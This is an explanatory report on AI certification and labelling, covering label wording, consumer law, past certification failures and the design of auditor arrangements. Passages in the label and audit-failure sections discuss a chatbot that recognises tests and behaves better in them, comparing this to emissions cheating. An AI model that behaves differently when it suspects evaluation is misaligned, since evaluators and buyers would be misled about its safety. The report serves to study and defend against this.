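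If the documents do cover the assistant, the officer can look in them for answers to five questions, in the order shown here. All the entries are invented.

| Question | What the assessor tested | What the hospital would use | What to do about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it the same version? | Version 3.2 | Version 3.4, built on a newer model | Buy version 3.2, or wait for the assessor to test 3.4 |
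| 2. Does it cover our patients' languages? | English | English and Polish | Keep Polish speakers on ordinary triage until the assistant passes a test in Polish |
| 3. Is it connected to the same tools? | Nothing beyond the patient's typed answers | The hospital's patient records | Switch the connection off, or have the assessor test it |
| 4. Did the test include patients like ours? | Adults aged 18 to 74 | All ages | Keep everyone else on ordinary triage |
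| 5. Does it have the same permissions? | Suggests a priority to a nurse, who decides | Places patients in the queue itself | Remove the permission and make a nurse confirm every priority |

The version comes first because the answers to the other four questions describe the version the assessor tested. If the supplier has since replaced the underlying model, good results in English may no longer hold. Some changes, such as a new button colour, need no new test, so the officer should ask for a list of changes and let the assessor, not the supplier, decide which ones matter. Until the assessor confirms that the results still apply, the hospital should treat version 3.4 as untested.

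The hospital can do some of the language testing itself. Suppose the assessor reports that the assistant gave too low a priority to six of 600 English-speaking patients, or 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2%. The hospital then tries 300 cases in Polish that its own clinicians have already graded, and the assistant gives too low a priority in 12 of them, or 4%. If 15% of patients speak Polish, the rate over all patients would be 1.45%. That is still below the certificate's upper bound, even though Polish speakers are four times as likely to be given too low a priority.

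Access to patient records could make the assistant safer. A blow to the head is more dangerous for someone taking blood thinners, and a confused patient may not mention them. But with records, the assistant can also fail in new ways, such as by relying on an outdated list of medicines or the file of someone with the same name. A test with the connection switched on should therefore include some wrong or missing records, since these are the cases most likely to cause trouble.

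The patients' ages matter because the same symptom can call for different priorities at different ages. A fever is urgent in a six-week-old baby but usually not in a healthy adult, and an older person can have a heart attack without chest pain. Suppose 55% of the hospital's patients are between 18 and 74, and 85% of those speak English. The certificate then covers about 47% of visits, or 37,400 a year. The officer should base the price on that number, since the supplier probably based its offer on all 80,000.

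As with the two email products, the assistant's permissions determine how many of its mistakes reach people. At a 1% error rate, it would assign too low a priority in about 374 of the 37,400 visits each year. About 94 of these mistakes would reach patients if nurses caught three-quarters of them, but all 374 would if the assistant placed patients in the queue itself.

The hospital shouldn't assume that its nurses will catch three-quarters of the mistakes. In interviews summarised by OwnYourAI, experts recommended that certifiers of medical AI assess how the clinician and the system perform together. If the assessor tested the assistant alone, the hospital can measure the catch rate by having nurses work through practice cases that include wrong suggestions. The certificate itself could lower that rate, because people in the bacteria experiment were less vigilant when they believed the system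 was certified. If nurses caught 65% instead of 75%, about 131 mistakes a year would get through. It would be sensible to keep "certified" off the nurses' screens and use the space for a limit they can act on, such as "not tested on patients under 18".

Before anyone relies on the assistant, the hospital can run it for four weeks, recording its suggestions without showing them to the nurses. Clinicians would then compare those suggestions with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. About 2,900 visits in that time would fall within the certificate's scope, and at the certified error rate the assistant would give too low a priority in about 29 of them. If the clinicians find 60 such mistakes, the certified rate doesn't hold in this hospital, and the assistant should stay switched off until the supplier and the assessor can explain why.

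## Wording the claim on the label

The supplier of the hospital's triage assistant advertised it as "Certified safe for triage", although the assessor had tested only one version, in English, on adults under 75. The results could have supported a claim limited to those conditions. Scheme owners can avoid this kind of overstatement by settling on wording the evidence supports before anyone designs the badge.

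### Six statements and the evidence they need

The table ranks six statements that a label might make, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

| Statement | What would make it false | Can evidence available in 2026 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The developer follows process P" | The audit covered another part of the company, or staff ignore the written process | Yes, with an outside audit |
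| "This version scored X on test T on date D" | The testers used a different version or test, or miscounted | Yes |
| "It scored better than reference R" | The gap comes from chance or from different test conditions | Yes, if the gap is large and both took the same test |
| "Testers did not find capability C with effort E" | One of the testers did find it, or they made less effort than stated | Yes, if the developer gave them enough access |
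| "It cannot do C" | Anybody gets it to do C once, by any method | Rarely |
| "It is safe" | It causes serious harm in a use that buyers expect the label to cover | No |

A parent would learn the most about a chatbot from "It is safe", if that were true, and almost nothing from a statement about the developer's processes. This puts scheme owners under constant pressure to choose a statement further down the table than their evidence supports.

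The biggest step is from "not found" to "cannot", because of the asymmetry Barnett and Thiergart describe. "Cannot" is easier to support when it depends on permissions rather than skill. The email assistant that only drafts replies has no tool for sending them, so an assessor can confirm that it "cannot send email" by checking how it is built. But "cannot write a convincing scam email" is a claim about the model's ability, and one success would disprove it.

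Calling a model "safe" requires a decision about how much harm is acceptable, which test results cannot determine. If a scheme owner sets a limit, the label should state it instead of using the word "safe".

### MLCommons' rules for quoting a grade

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are a good model for reporting a score. A company that publishes its overall grade must name the language, the benchmark, its version and the system tested. A footnote must give the date the company retrieved the result from MLCommons' website. In the guidelines' example, the fictional SmartAI Chat Model 3.2 earns a "Very Good" on version 1.0 of the benchmark in US English.

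Companies may publish only official results. Developers run the practice tests repeatedly while they adjust a system, so without this rule a company could advertise its best practice run. A company may compare its grade only with grades from the same benchmark, version and language. If it combines several results, it must cite each one and explain how it combined them, and it must not present the combined result as official. It also must not imply that MLCommons endorses the product.

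The rules leave two gaps. The retrieval date shows when somebody looked up the grade, which may be long after the test, so a label should give the test date too. The required sentence also omits that a "Very Good" grade is relative to a reference system and that the test used only single prompts, neither of which a buyer has reason to suspect.

MLCommons describes a "Good" grade as both "competitive" and "minimum acceptable" on the same page, but the two terms mean different things. "Competitive" compares the chatbot with others. MLCommons can check this from its own results, and it can be true even if every chatbot on the market is bad. "Minimum acceptable" means that somebody has decided how much harm is tolerable and that this chatbot stays within that limit, but the formula for the grade contains no such limit. It also implies that lower grades are unacceptable, including those of three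 of the fifteen systems on MLCommons' first public list.

Suppose the reference system improves, and a chatbot that hasn't changed drops from Good to Fair. The drop would mean that other chatbots have overtaken it if Good means "competitive", but that it has become unacceptable if Good means "minimum acceptable". MLCommons should keep the comparison with other chatbots and remove the judgment about acceptability. Even "competitive" overstates a grade that allows almost one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference. A plainer wording would be "Gives harmful answers about as often as the chatbots we compare it with".

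### Laws that bind AI labels

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, including deceptive claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges a label by its net impression, the overall message it leaves with a reasonable reader. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, explain that sellers must identify every claim a label reasonably conveys, stated or implied, and have a reasonable basis for each one before they use the label. If the label is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how reasonable members of that group would read it. The homework company would therefore need evidence for whatever parents reasonably take "safety tested" to mean, not just proof that somebody ran a test.

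The FTC has already applied Section 5 to claims about how well AI products work. In November 2024, it accused Evolv, whose AI security scanners were in more than 800 US schools, of falsely advertising that they would detect all weapons. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials responded by making the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A single counterexample disproves "detects all weapons", just as it would disprove "cannot do C". The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its tests or their results and let some schools cancel their contracts.

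The FTC brought a case against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) reports that the underlying model was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic text. The FTC alleged that the model's training suited it only to academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. The final order, as the FTC describes it, bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence at the time. A seller would make a similar mistake by using a chatbot's score on homework questions to advertise how it treats distressed pupils.

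Both companies settled, and the orders bind only them. Section 5 binds other sellers too, and the cases indicate how the FTC is likely to apply it. Section 5 protects organisations as well as families. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes from a later case against Cox Media Group that the FTC is prepared to act when deceptive AI claims harm businesses.

European Union consumer law also applies to AI labels. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) amended its general ban on misleading consumers, which covers false or deceptive information about any product's risks, fitness for purpose and test results. An older rule, still in force, forbids sellers to claim an approval they don't have or whose terms they don't meet. The directive forbids them to present something the law requires of every competing product as if it were special to theirs. Once the AI Act's rules apply to recruitment tools, for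 example, a seller could break this rule by using "Complies with the EU AI Act" to make its tool stand out.

These EU rules protect consumers. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that other laws govern sales between businesses, though member states may extend the same protection to business buyers. A consumer and a company that buy the same chatbot may therefore have different rights.

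### Rules for environmental labels that AI schemes can borrow

The Green Guides are a useful precedent because they show in detail how the FTC interprets seals. They apply only to environmental claims, however, and don't bind anyone directly, because the FTC must still prove a breach of Section 5. *Certifications and seals of approval*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), contains eight examples, four of which carry over well to AI.

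| The FTC's example | Why it is deceptive | What an AI label should do |
|---|---|---|
| A paint maker awards its own "GreenLogo" seal | Buyers assume that an independent expert awarded it | State that the developer awarded the seal, and for what |
| A lighting firm displays the logo of an association it belongs to | The association never evaluated the product | Keep membership logos off the product, or state that the group did not test it |
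| A "Certified Non-Toxic" seal comes from a certifier whose standards industry members can veto | The seal suggests independence | Make the industry's control obvious |
| A globe seal covers only chemical emissions | Buyers assume much wider benefits | Put the basis of the award in the seal |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a standards body. If they could block changes to its standards, a seal that looked independent would be misleading by the FTC's reasoning in the veto example. A name that made the industry's role clear might solve the problem. In another example, the FTC accepts a seal from "The Forest Products Industry Association" because the name shows that it is an industry body.

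Hiring an outside certifier doesn't transfer responsibility either. The seller still needs evidence for everything that the seal reasonably conveys.

The EU's rules on sustainability labels are stricter and might apply to some AI labels. Since 27 September 2026, with no transition period, companies may show consumers a sustainability label only if it was established by a public authority or is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all sellers on fair terms, consult experts and interested parties, and withdraw the label from products that break its rules. A competent third party, independent of the scheme owner and the seller, must monitor compliance. The European Commission says a seller may own the scheme, but the monitor must be a separate legal entity from the scheme owner.

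A sustainability label promotes a product by its environmental or social characteristics. The directive's examples of social characteristics include working conditions, human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments. A label that promotes a recruitment tool as fair to women might meet this definition, but a label about self-harm advice probably doesn't. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A cautious scheme owner could meet the directive's requirements anyway, since they are sensible for any mark.

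Two other European rules would make good policy for AI. The Commission's guidance on environmental claims advises sellers generally not to make a claim if they have no room to give its specifics. EU chemicals law bars the words "non-toxic" and "non-harmful" from the labels of the mixtures it covers. An AI scheme could similarly ban the word "safe".

### Short claims, long claims and no claim

Readers may skip a long, qualified claim, even if it is accurate, and conclude too much from a short one. Lawyers tend to prefer the long version and designers the short one, both with good reason. But an unread qualification does more harm than it seems to, because a parent who skips it may still notice that the chatbot has a label and count that in its favour. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, even a panel listing poor security features doubled the odds that people would choose a device.

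Layered labels offer a compromise, with a short front line, a second layer for the conditions and limits, and a link to the full record. The front line must not mislead someone who reads nothing else. The FTC applies a similar rule to links. In its window cleaner example, a seal may send readers to a website for details only because the label isn't misleading without them. Since almost nobody in Caven and colleagues' study opened the linked pages, a limitation that would change a parent's decision belongs on the front.

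A scheme could issue warnings, such as "can give harmful answers about self-harm in long chats", instead of clearances. Warnings need less evidence, but few developers will volunteer to print one, so warnings usually need a law or an independent reviewer. If every chatbot has the same fault, they all carry the same warning, which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

A scheme could also publish its results only for specialists, with no consumer label. Parents would lose a source of information, and the only badges left would be those that sellers design for themselves. Publishing only for specialists is still the best choice for dangerous capabilities, because the details that must accompany "not found" don't fit on a badge. A layered label is better for a measured failure rate in a specific use, and a warning is better for a hazard that testers have demonstrated.

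### A complete label for an invented chatbot

Suppose the homework chatbot is called Larch Tutor, and an outside assessor has tested how it responds to pupils in distress. All the details are invented. The front line has 22 words:

> In September 2026, Larch Tutor 2.4 gave harmful answers about self-harm in 6 of 3,000 English test chats. Long chats not tested.

The same result would support "99.8% of test chats were free of harmful answers", but that wording could lead readers to round up to "safe". The line has no shield or tick beside it because Johnson and colleagues found that a security icon made people expect more protection, even though the facts were the same.

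The second layer appears directly below the front line on the product page and on the back of any printed leaflet.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did we test? | Larch Tutor 2.4, built on the model Heron 5, with its content filter on and web search off |
| How did we test it? | We ran 3,000 different simulated chats with distressed pupils aged 11 to 16. Each had 4 to 20 messages, and two people read every chat. |
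| What counted as harmful? | Encouraging self-harm, describing a method, or failing to suggest help to a pupil who mentioned a plan |
| How certain is the result? | In chats like these, the true rate is probably below 1 in 250 (95% confidence) |
| How does it compare? | The 11 other school chatbots that took this test gave between 2 and 40 harmful answers |
| What did we not test? | Chats of more than 20 messages, other languages, web search, the accuracy of medical advice, and pupils who try to get round the safeguards |
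| Is this an approval? | No. It is a test result for one version. |
| Who did the test, and who paid? | Northgate Assessment, an outside firm, for a fee from Larch |

The comparison is there because few parents can tell whether six in 3,000 is a good result. It doesn't show that six is acceptable, so the answer about approval has to stay.

The linked record is for purchasing officers, journalists and other assessors. As Barnett and Thiergart propose, it lists the assumptions behind the test, with an outside expert's view of each, and omits only details that could help attackers.

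| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Build 2.4.17; Heron 5 as of 12 August 2026; standard randomness; memory off; full instructions attached |
| Test dates | 7 to 25 September 2026 |
| Results by age | Ages 11 to 13: 1 harmful answer in 1,500 chats. Ages 14 to 16: 5 in 1,500. |
| Signs of test awareness | The chatbot's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 410 chats. All six harmful answers came from the other 2,590. |
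| Assumption: the list of harms is complete | Six school counsellors drew it up from incident reports. Reviewer: reasonable for self-harm, no evidence on other harms. |
| Assumption: the chats resemble real ones | Teachers who tried to tell simulated chats from real ones were right 61% of the time. Reviewer: partly justified. |
| Assumption: the testers tried hard enough | They imitated distressed pupils and did not attack the safeguards. Reviewer: not justified for pupils who do. |
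| Assumption: the chatbot behaves the same when it does not suspect a test | Reviewer: unknown, because six failures are too few to tell. |
| Attachments | Scoring rules, 100 sample chats, and the six harmful answers with any methods removed |

The reviewer is right to be cautious about test awareness. Even if test awareness made no difference, all six harmful answers would fall outside those 410 chats by chance about 41% of the time.

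### Three misleading claims rewritten

A parent will read the label "ISO/IEC 42001 certified: AI you can trust" as a verdict on the chatbot. The seller could instead write, "An accredited auditor found that our AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor did not test this chatbot." The FTC suggests the same kind of correction for the lighting firm, which may mention its membership in an association if it adds that the association has not evaluated the product.

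Suppose a seller labels Larch Tutor "50% safer than the leading chatbot" because it gave 10 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts and a rival called Beacon gave 20. The seller could instead write, "On the same 2,000 English prompts in October 2026, Larch Tutor 2.4 gave 10 harmful answers and Beacon 7 gave 20." But two equally safe chatbots would show a gap this large about one time in ten, so the seller should test more prompts before comparing them. Percentages can mislead even when the difference is real. The Green Guides give the example of a rug labeled "50% more recycled content" after its maker raised that content from 2% to 3%.

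**"Cannot be used for hacking."** In the earlier practice break-ins, the model behind the homework chatbot failed on all 50 systems with a small token budget and broke into six with a larger one. An accurate label would read, "With its refusals and filters off, and up to 10 million tokens per run, the model behind this chatbot broke into 6 of 50 practice systems." The seller is unlikely to print that, so it should drop the claim.

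### Testing whether readers understand the label

Before launch, the scheme owner should test what people conclude from the front line. For example, it could recruit 1,200 parents with no connection to the scheme and randomly split them into three groups of 400. Each parent would choose a homework chatbot from a realistic product page with prices and features. One group's page would have no label, another's would have a "Safety tested" badge, and the third's would have the front line from the worked label.

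After they choose, the page disappears. Participants first describe in their own words what they learned about the chatbot's safety, since a list of options would give them ideas. They then mark several statements as true, false or "I can't tell":

- Larch Tutor gave some harmful answers in testing.
- Testers tried chats that lasted an hour.
- The test results also apply to chats in Spanish.
- The government has approved Larch Tutor.
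- Somebody has checked that its medical advice is accurate.

Of the five statements, only the first is true according to the label. The other four measure overreading, the share of people who believe something the label doesn't support. The study needs a group that sees no label because some parents will assume the government approves school chatbots whatever is on the page. Participants should also make a practical decision, such as whether the test results would help them judge the chatbot for a child who writes to it in Polish for an hour every night.

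The scheme owner should set the pass mark in advance. The pass mark might require that at least 80% of people who saw the front line know that the chatbot gave some harmful answers. For each unsupported statement, it might also require that the share of people who believe the statement be less than 10 percentage points higher among those who saw the front line than among those who saw no label, even at the 95% upper bound of the difference.

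Suppose 12% of the group shown no label and 31% of the group shown the front line believe that testers tried hour-long chats. The label fails, perhaps because "long" means different things to different people. The scheme owner changes the last sentence to "Chats over 20 messages not tested", which brings the front line to 24 words, and repeats the test with new participants. This time the shares are 12% and 16%, an increase of four points with an upper bound of about eight, so the new wording passes on that statement.

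Purchasing officers need their own test, because they read labels for a different purpose and can ask for the record. The developer should not write the questions for either test, since it benefits from easy ones.

A good survey result doesn't protect the seller in court. The European Commission notes that the EU's "average consumer" standard is not a statistical test, so authorities can find a label misleading without a survey. The results are still useful evidence of how readers understand the label. If the front line still fails after several revisions, the scheme owner should publish the record and leave the consumer mark off.

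## How marks have given false assurance and which safeguards worked

Readers have to take the evidence behind a label on trust, so even a well-worded label can mislead them. Investigators documented in detail the different ways four older marks failed. In Gujarat, India, researchers also rebuilt an audit system and measured whether the auditors became more honest.

### Nobody checks the claim

In 2009, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the Energy Star mark for 20 products that did not exist. They gave the companies websites and rented mailboxes. Energy Star certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

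One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which GAO described in its application as "surprisingly quiet". Officials later said that probably nobody had read the description, because the efficiency figures were plausible enough to pass the automated system. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It did question the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on its list, but accepted an email confirming the figure. Real firms found the invented companies on Energy Star's website and tried to buy goods from them.

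Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Officials checked with the outside body about a light bulb and a ventilating fan, and rejected both. For a room air cleaner, which the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached, they only asked GAO whether it met the safety standard, and approved it when GAO said yes. The rule requiring outside evidence therefore worked only when officials contacted the outside body.

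GAO did not measure how many real products fell short of the standard. Officials said that they tested some products after sale and that manufacturers reported one another. Competitors' complaints had led to government action over Haier freezers and LG refrigerators. But those controls work only after people have bought the product.

### The wrong firms apply

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on an isolated computer and looked for spyware.

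| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal, a stricter rival | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products get it more often than bad ones. Edelman calculated that TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The pattern also held among sites with web forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

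Economists use the term adverse selection when the firms with the most to hide are the keenest to get a mark. TRUSTe made its mark easy for such firms to get by relying mainly on applicants' own assessments, and it charged each certified site up to $7,999 a year. It revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

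TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman's figures are compatible with this, because certification may have improved sites that were still worse than average afterwards. TRUSTe's rules also didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so Edelman was partly measuring things the seal didn't cover, though few visitors would have known that.

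BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely. Its sites did better in Edelman's data, though there were too few of them to be sure the difference was real. But it had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. An AI scheme that tests thoroughly could have the same trouble growing.

### The product is tuned to the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratories had measured emissions correctly, but only under conditions that the cars could recognise. University researchers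 found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

Graulich's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* explains that the scandal prompted ANTICSS, a project that looked for similar behaviour in household appliances. The EU funded it from 2018 to 2021, with 19 partners in eight countries. Oeko-Institut's *More than cheating software* reports that the team developed special measurements for 18 suspicious cases in eight product groups, because the standard tests usually can't reveal such tricks.

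A manufacturer can also do this without hidden software by giving the laboratory special instructions, for example to remove a part that every household leaves in place. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, describes a borderline case in which customers get the instructions too, but hardly anyone uses the appliance that way. The team estimated that all these practices could lose between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of energy savings a year (roughly 110 to 1,660 gigawatt-hours), though the upper figure comes from a largely theoretical scenario. VDE's *New ways of circumvention identified* reports that the team thought a loss of trust in energy labels would do more damage than the wasted energy.

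### The evidence covers one version and the certificate covers two

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. Builders had covered the tower with Reynobond 55 PE, an aluminium panel with a plastic core sold by the company Arconic. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, explains that builders could either rivet the panel flat to a frame or fold it into a "cassette" and hang it on hidden rails, as they did at Grenfell.

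The trade magazine Building reports that the riveted version of Arconic's panel earned a B in a fire test and the cassette version failed "disastrously". Arconic gave only the riveted result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products. In January 2008, the BBA issued a certificate that gave both versions a B. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24* reports that Arconic's contract required it to hand over all its test data. Arconic's president denied deliberate concealment and said the BBA's auditors had never asked about the failed test.

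The certificate was also out of date by the time the builders relied on it. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower’s cladding system were tested* reports that Arconic downgraded both versions to an E rating in January 2014 and told its sales staff to stop using the B rating. That April, Arconic still sent the old certificate to the firm installing the cladding. A reviewer recommended in 2016 that the BBA exclude cassettes from the certificate. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*, the revised certificate did not appear until August 2017, two months after the fire.

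NZ Herald quotes the Inquiry's finding that Arconic sold the panel on a statement about fire performance "that it knew to be false". Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* notes that the Inquiry also criticised the BBA and other certification and test bodies. Even a careful reader of the certificate would have concluded that cassettes had passed. The BBA needed to see every result, including the failures, and to certify only the version that had passed.

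### The likeliest failure for an AI mark

The cladding failure is the one an AI mark is most likely to repeat, because it doesn't require a dishonest seller. The cladding panel had two versions, while a chatbot with four on/off settings has 16 configurations, or 192 over a year of monthly updates. An assessor may have tested only one of them. A seller who adds web search and leaves the old seal on the page is applying a test result to an untested product, perhaps without noticing.

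Tuning to the test is probably harder to prevent. A complete set of Arconic's test reports would have exposed the problem with the cassettes, but there is no equivalent file that would expose a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. Assessors can adapt the ANTICSS approach by changing details of the standard test that shouldn't affect the result and investigating any change in the result.

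Any voluntary scheme that is easy to pass risks adverse selection. The scheme owner can check for it as Edelman did, by running the same test on a sample of products that never applied. Self-awarded badges and unchecked information cards have the weakness that GAO exploited, which is the simplest failure to fix.

### Changing who hires, pays and checks the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in and around two large cities to the new system for two years.

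| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

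Under the ordinary system, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But a typical audit cost less than taking the readings properly, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

Duflo and colleagues also sent the colleges to some factories in the ordinary system to compare the auditors' readings with independent ones. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

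Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed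 behaviour mainly where penalties were likely.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a factory can bribe a well-paid auditor, and if factories choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win business. The researchers also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

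A scheme owner could adopt this system without a new law, because it decides who may use its mark. Sellers would pay a flat fee into a fund, and the scheme owner would assign assessors by lot. A second assessor would repeat a random fifth of the tests through an ordinary customer account. If an assessor falsified ten reports, there would be an 89% chance of at least one being retested.

The accuracy bonus would need more care for chatbots. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. A chatbot may change in that time, so the seller would have to keep the tested version available. Two honest assessors can also get different results by chance, and paying them for matching each other could reward them when both miss the same fault. Paying extra for real failures that the other assessor missed would be better.

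Energy Star tightened its certification process after GAO's investigation. GAO reported that the EPA planned to have approved laboratories and trade organisations test most kinds of product before certification, and Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes a wider overhaul of the programme's standards and certification process. Since 2011, an independent certifier has had to approve each product using results from a recognised laboratory, and certifiers also retest some products already on sale. These checks would make it much harder to get a petrol-powered alarm clock certified. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, so Energy Star still has the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

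### The AI assurance proposals of 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the US government in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they later agreed to. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' own minimum standards for safety controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against.

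The table compares the accord and two other proposals with the Gujarat experiment.

| | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent colleges |
| Six-company accord | The company | Presumably the company | Nobody named in the deadlines |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion | Under discussion | Under discussion |
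| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse, with government oversight |

The accord is closest to Gujarat's ordinary system, in which the audited firm hires the auditor. Each company could improve on that system without waiting for anyone by signing a contract of several years at a fixed fee, giving up the right to dismiss the auditor over its findings, and letting an outsider repeat part of the auditor's work. A board committee is supposed to review each company's compliance, but it would be checking the company, not the auditor.

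The standards body is harder to judge because it is still taking shape. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to an essay by Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation funded by the US brokers it oversees, but a government agency supervises it. An AI body with the same kind of funding but no government supervision would depend on the companies it judges.

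The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to audits. But the proposal's four main recommendations do not include repeat tests, and accreditation alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because companies that expect bad results can stay out and those that pay can threaten to leave.

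Government oversight does not guarantee independence either. The proposal itself warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Other proposals would change who does the testing. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require leading laboratories to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Embedded evaluators would see far more than an assessor who has only a week and an ordinary user account. But Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so evaluators should probably rotate between companies. Elon Musk wants rival companies to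 test one another's models. Rivals have reason to look for faults, as the complaints about Haier and LG showed, but they might also exaggerate them or agree to go easy on each other.

The Center for Democracy and Technology surveys proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry but offers no scheme of its own. The proposals differ on who selects, pays and checks the assessor. The center expects outside assessment to involve fewer conflicts of interest than purely internal review, but finds little agreement on which risks matter most. Nobody can score assessors' accuracy until there is agreement on what they should measure. Miranda Bogen, who directs the center's governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what they find. The Gujarat results support this, since factories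 cleaned up mainly where they risked severe penalties.

### When an imperfect mark is worth having

A mark can do some good even if it sometimes goes to the wrong product. It gives sellers a reason to improve, as Chile's food warnings did for cereal makers, and it can help buyers avoid the worst products. But it also makes some users less careful, so its value depends on whether the products they choose improve enough to make up for that.

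Suppose 60 of 100 homework chatbots are good and make one serious mistake per 1,000 conversations, while the other 40 make ten. A school that picks one at random can expect 4.6 mistakes per 1,000 conversations. If teachers catch half of them, 2.3 get through. Now suppose a scheme certifies 90% of the good chatbots and some of the bad ones, and the school picks at random from those with the mark.

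| Bad chatbots that get the mark | Mistakes per 1,000 conversations | Share teachers must catch for the mark to help |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | More than 13% |
| 60% | 3.8 | More than 39% |
| 90% | 4.6 | More than 50% |

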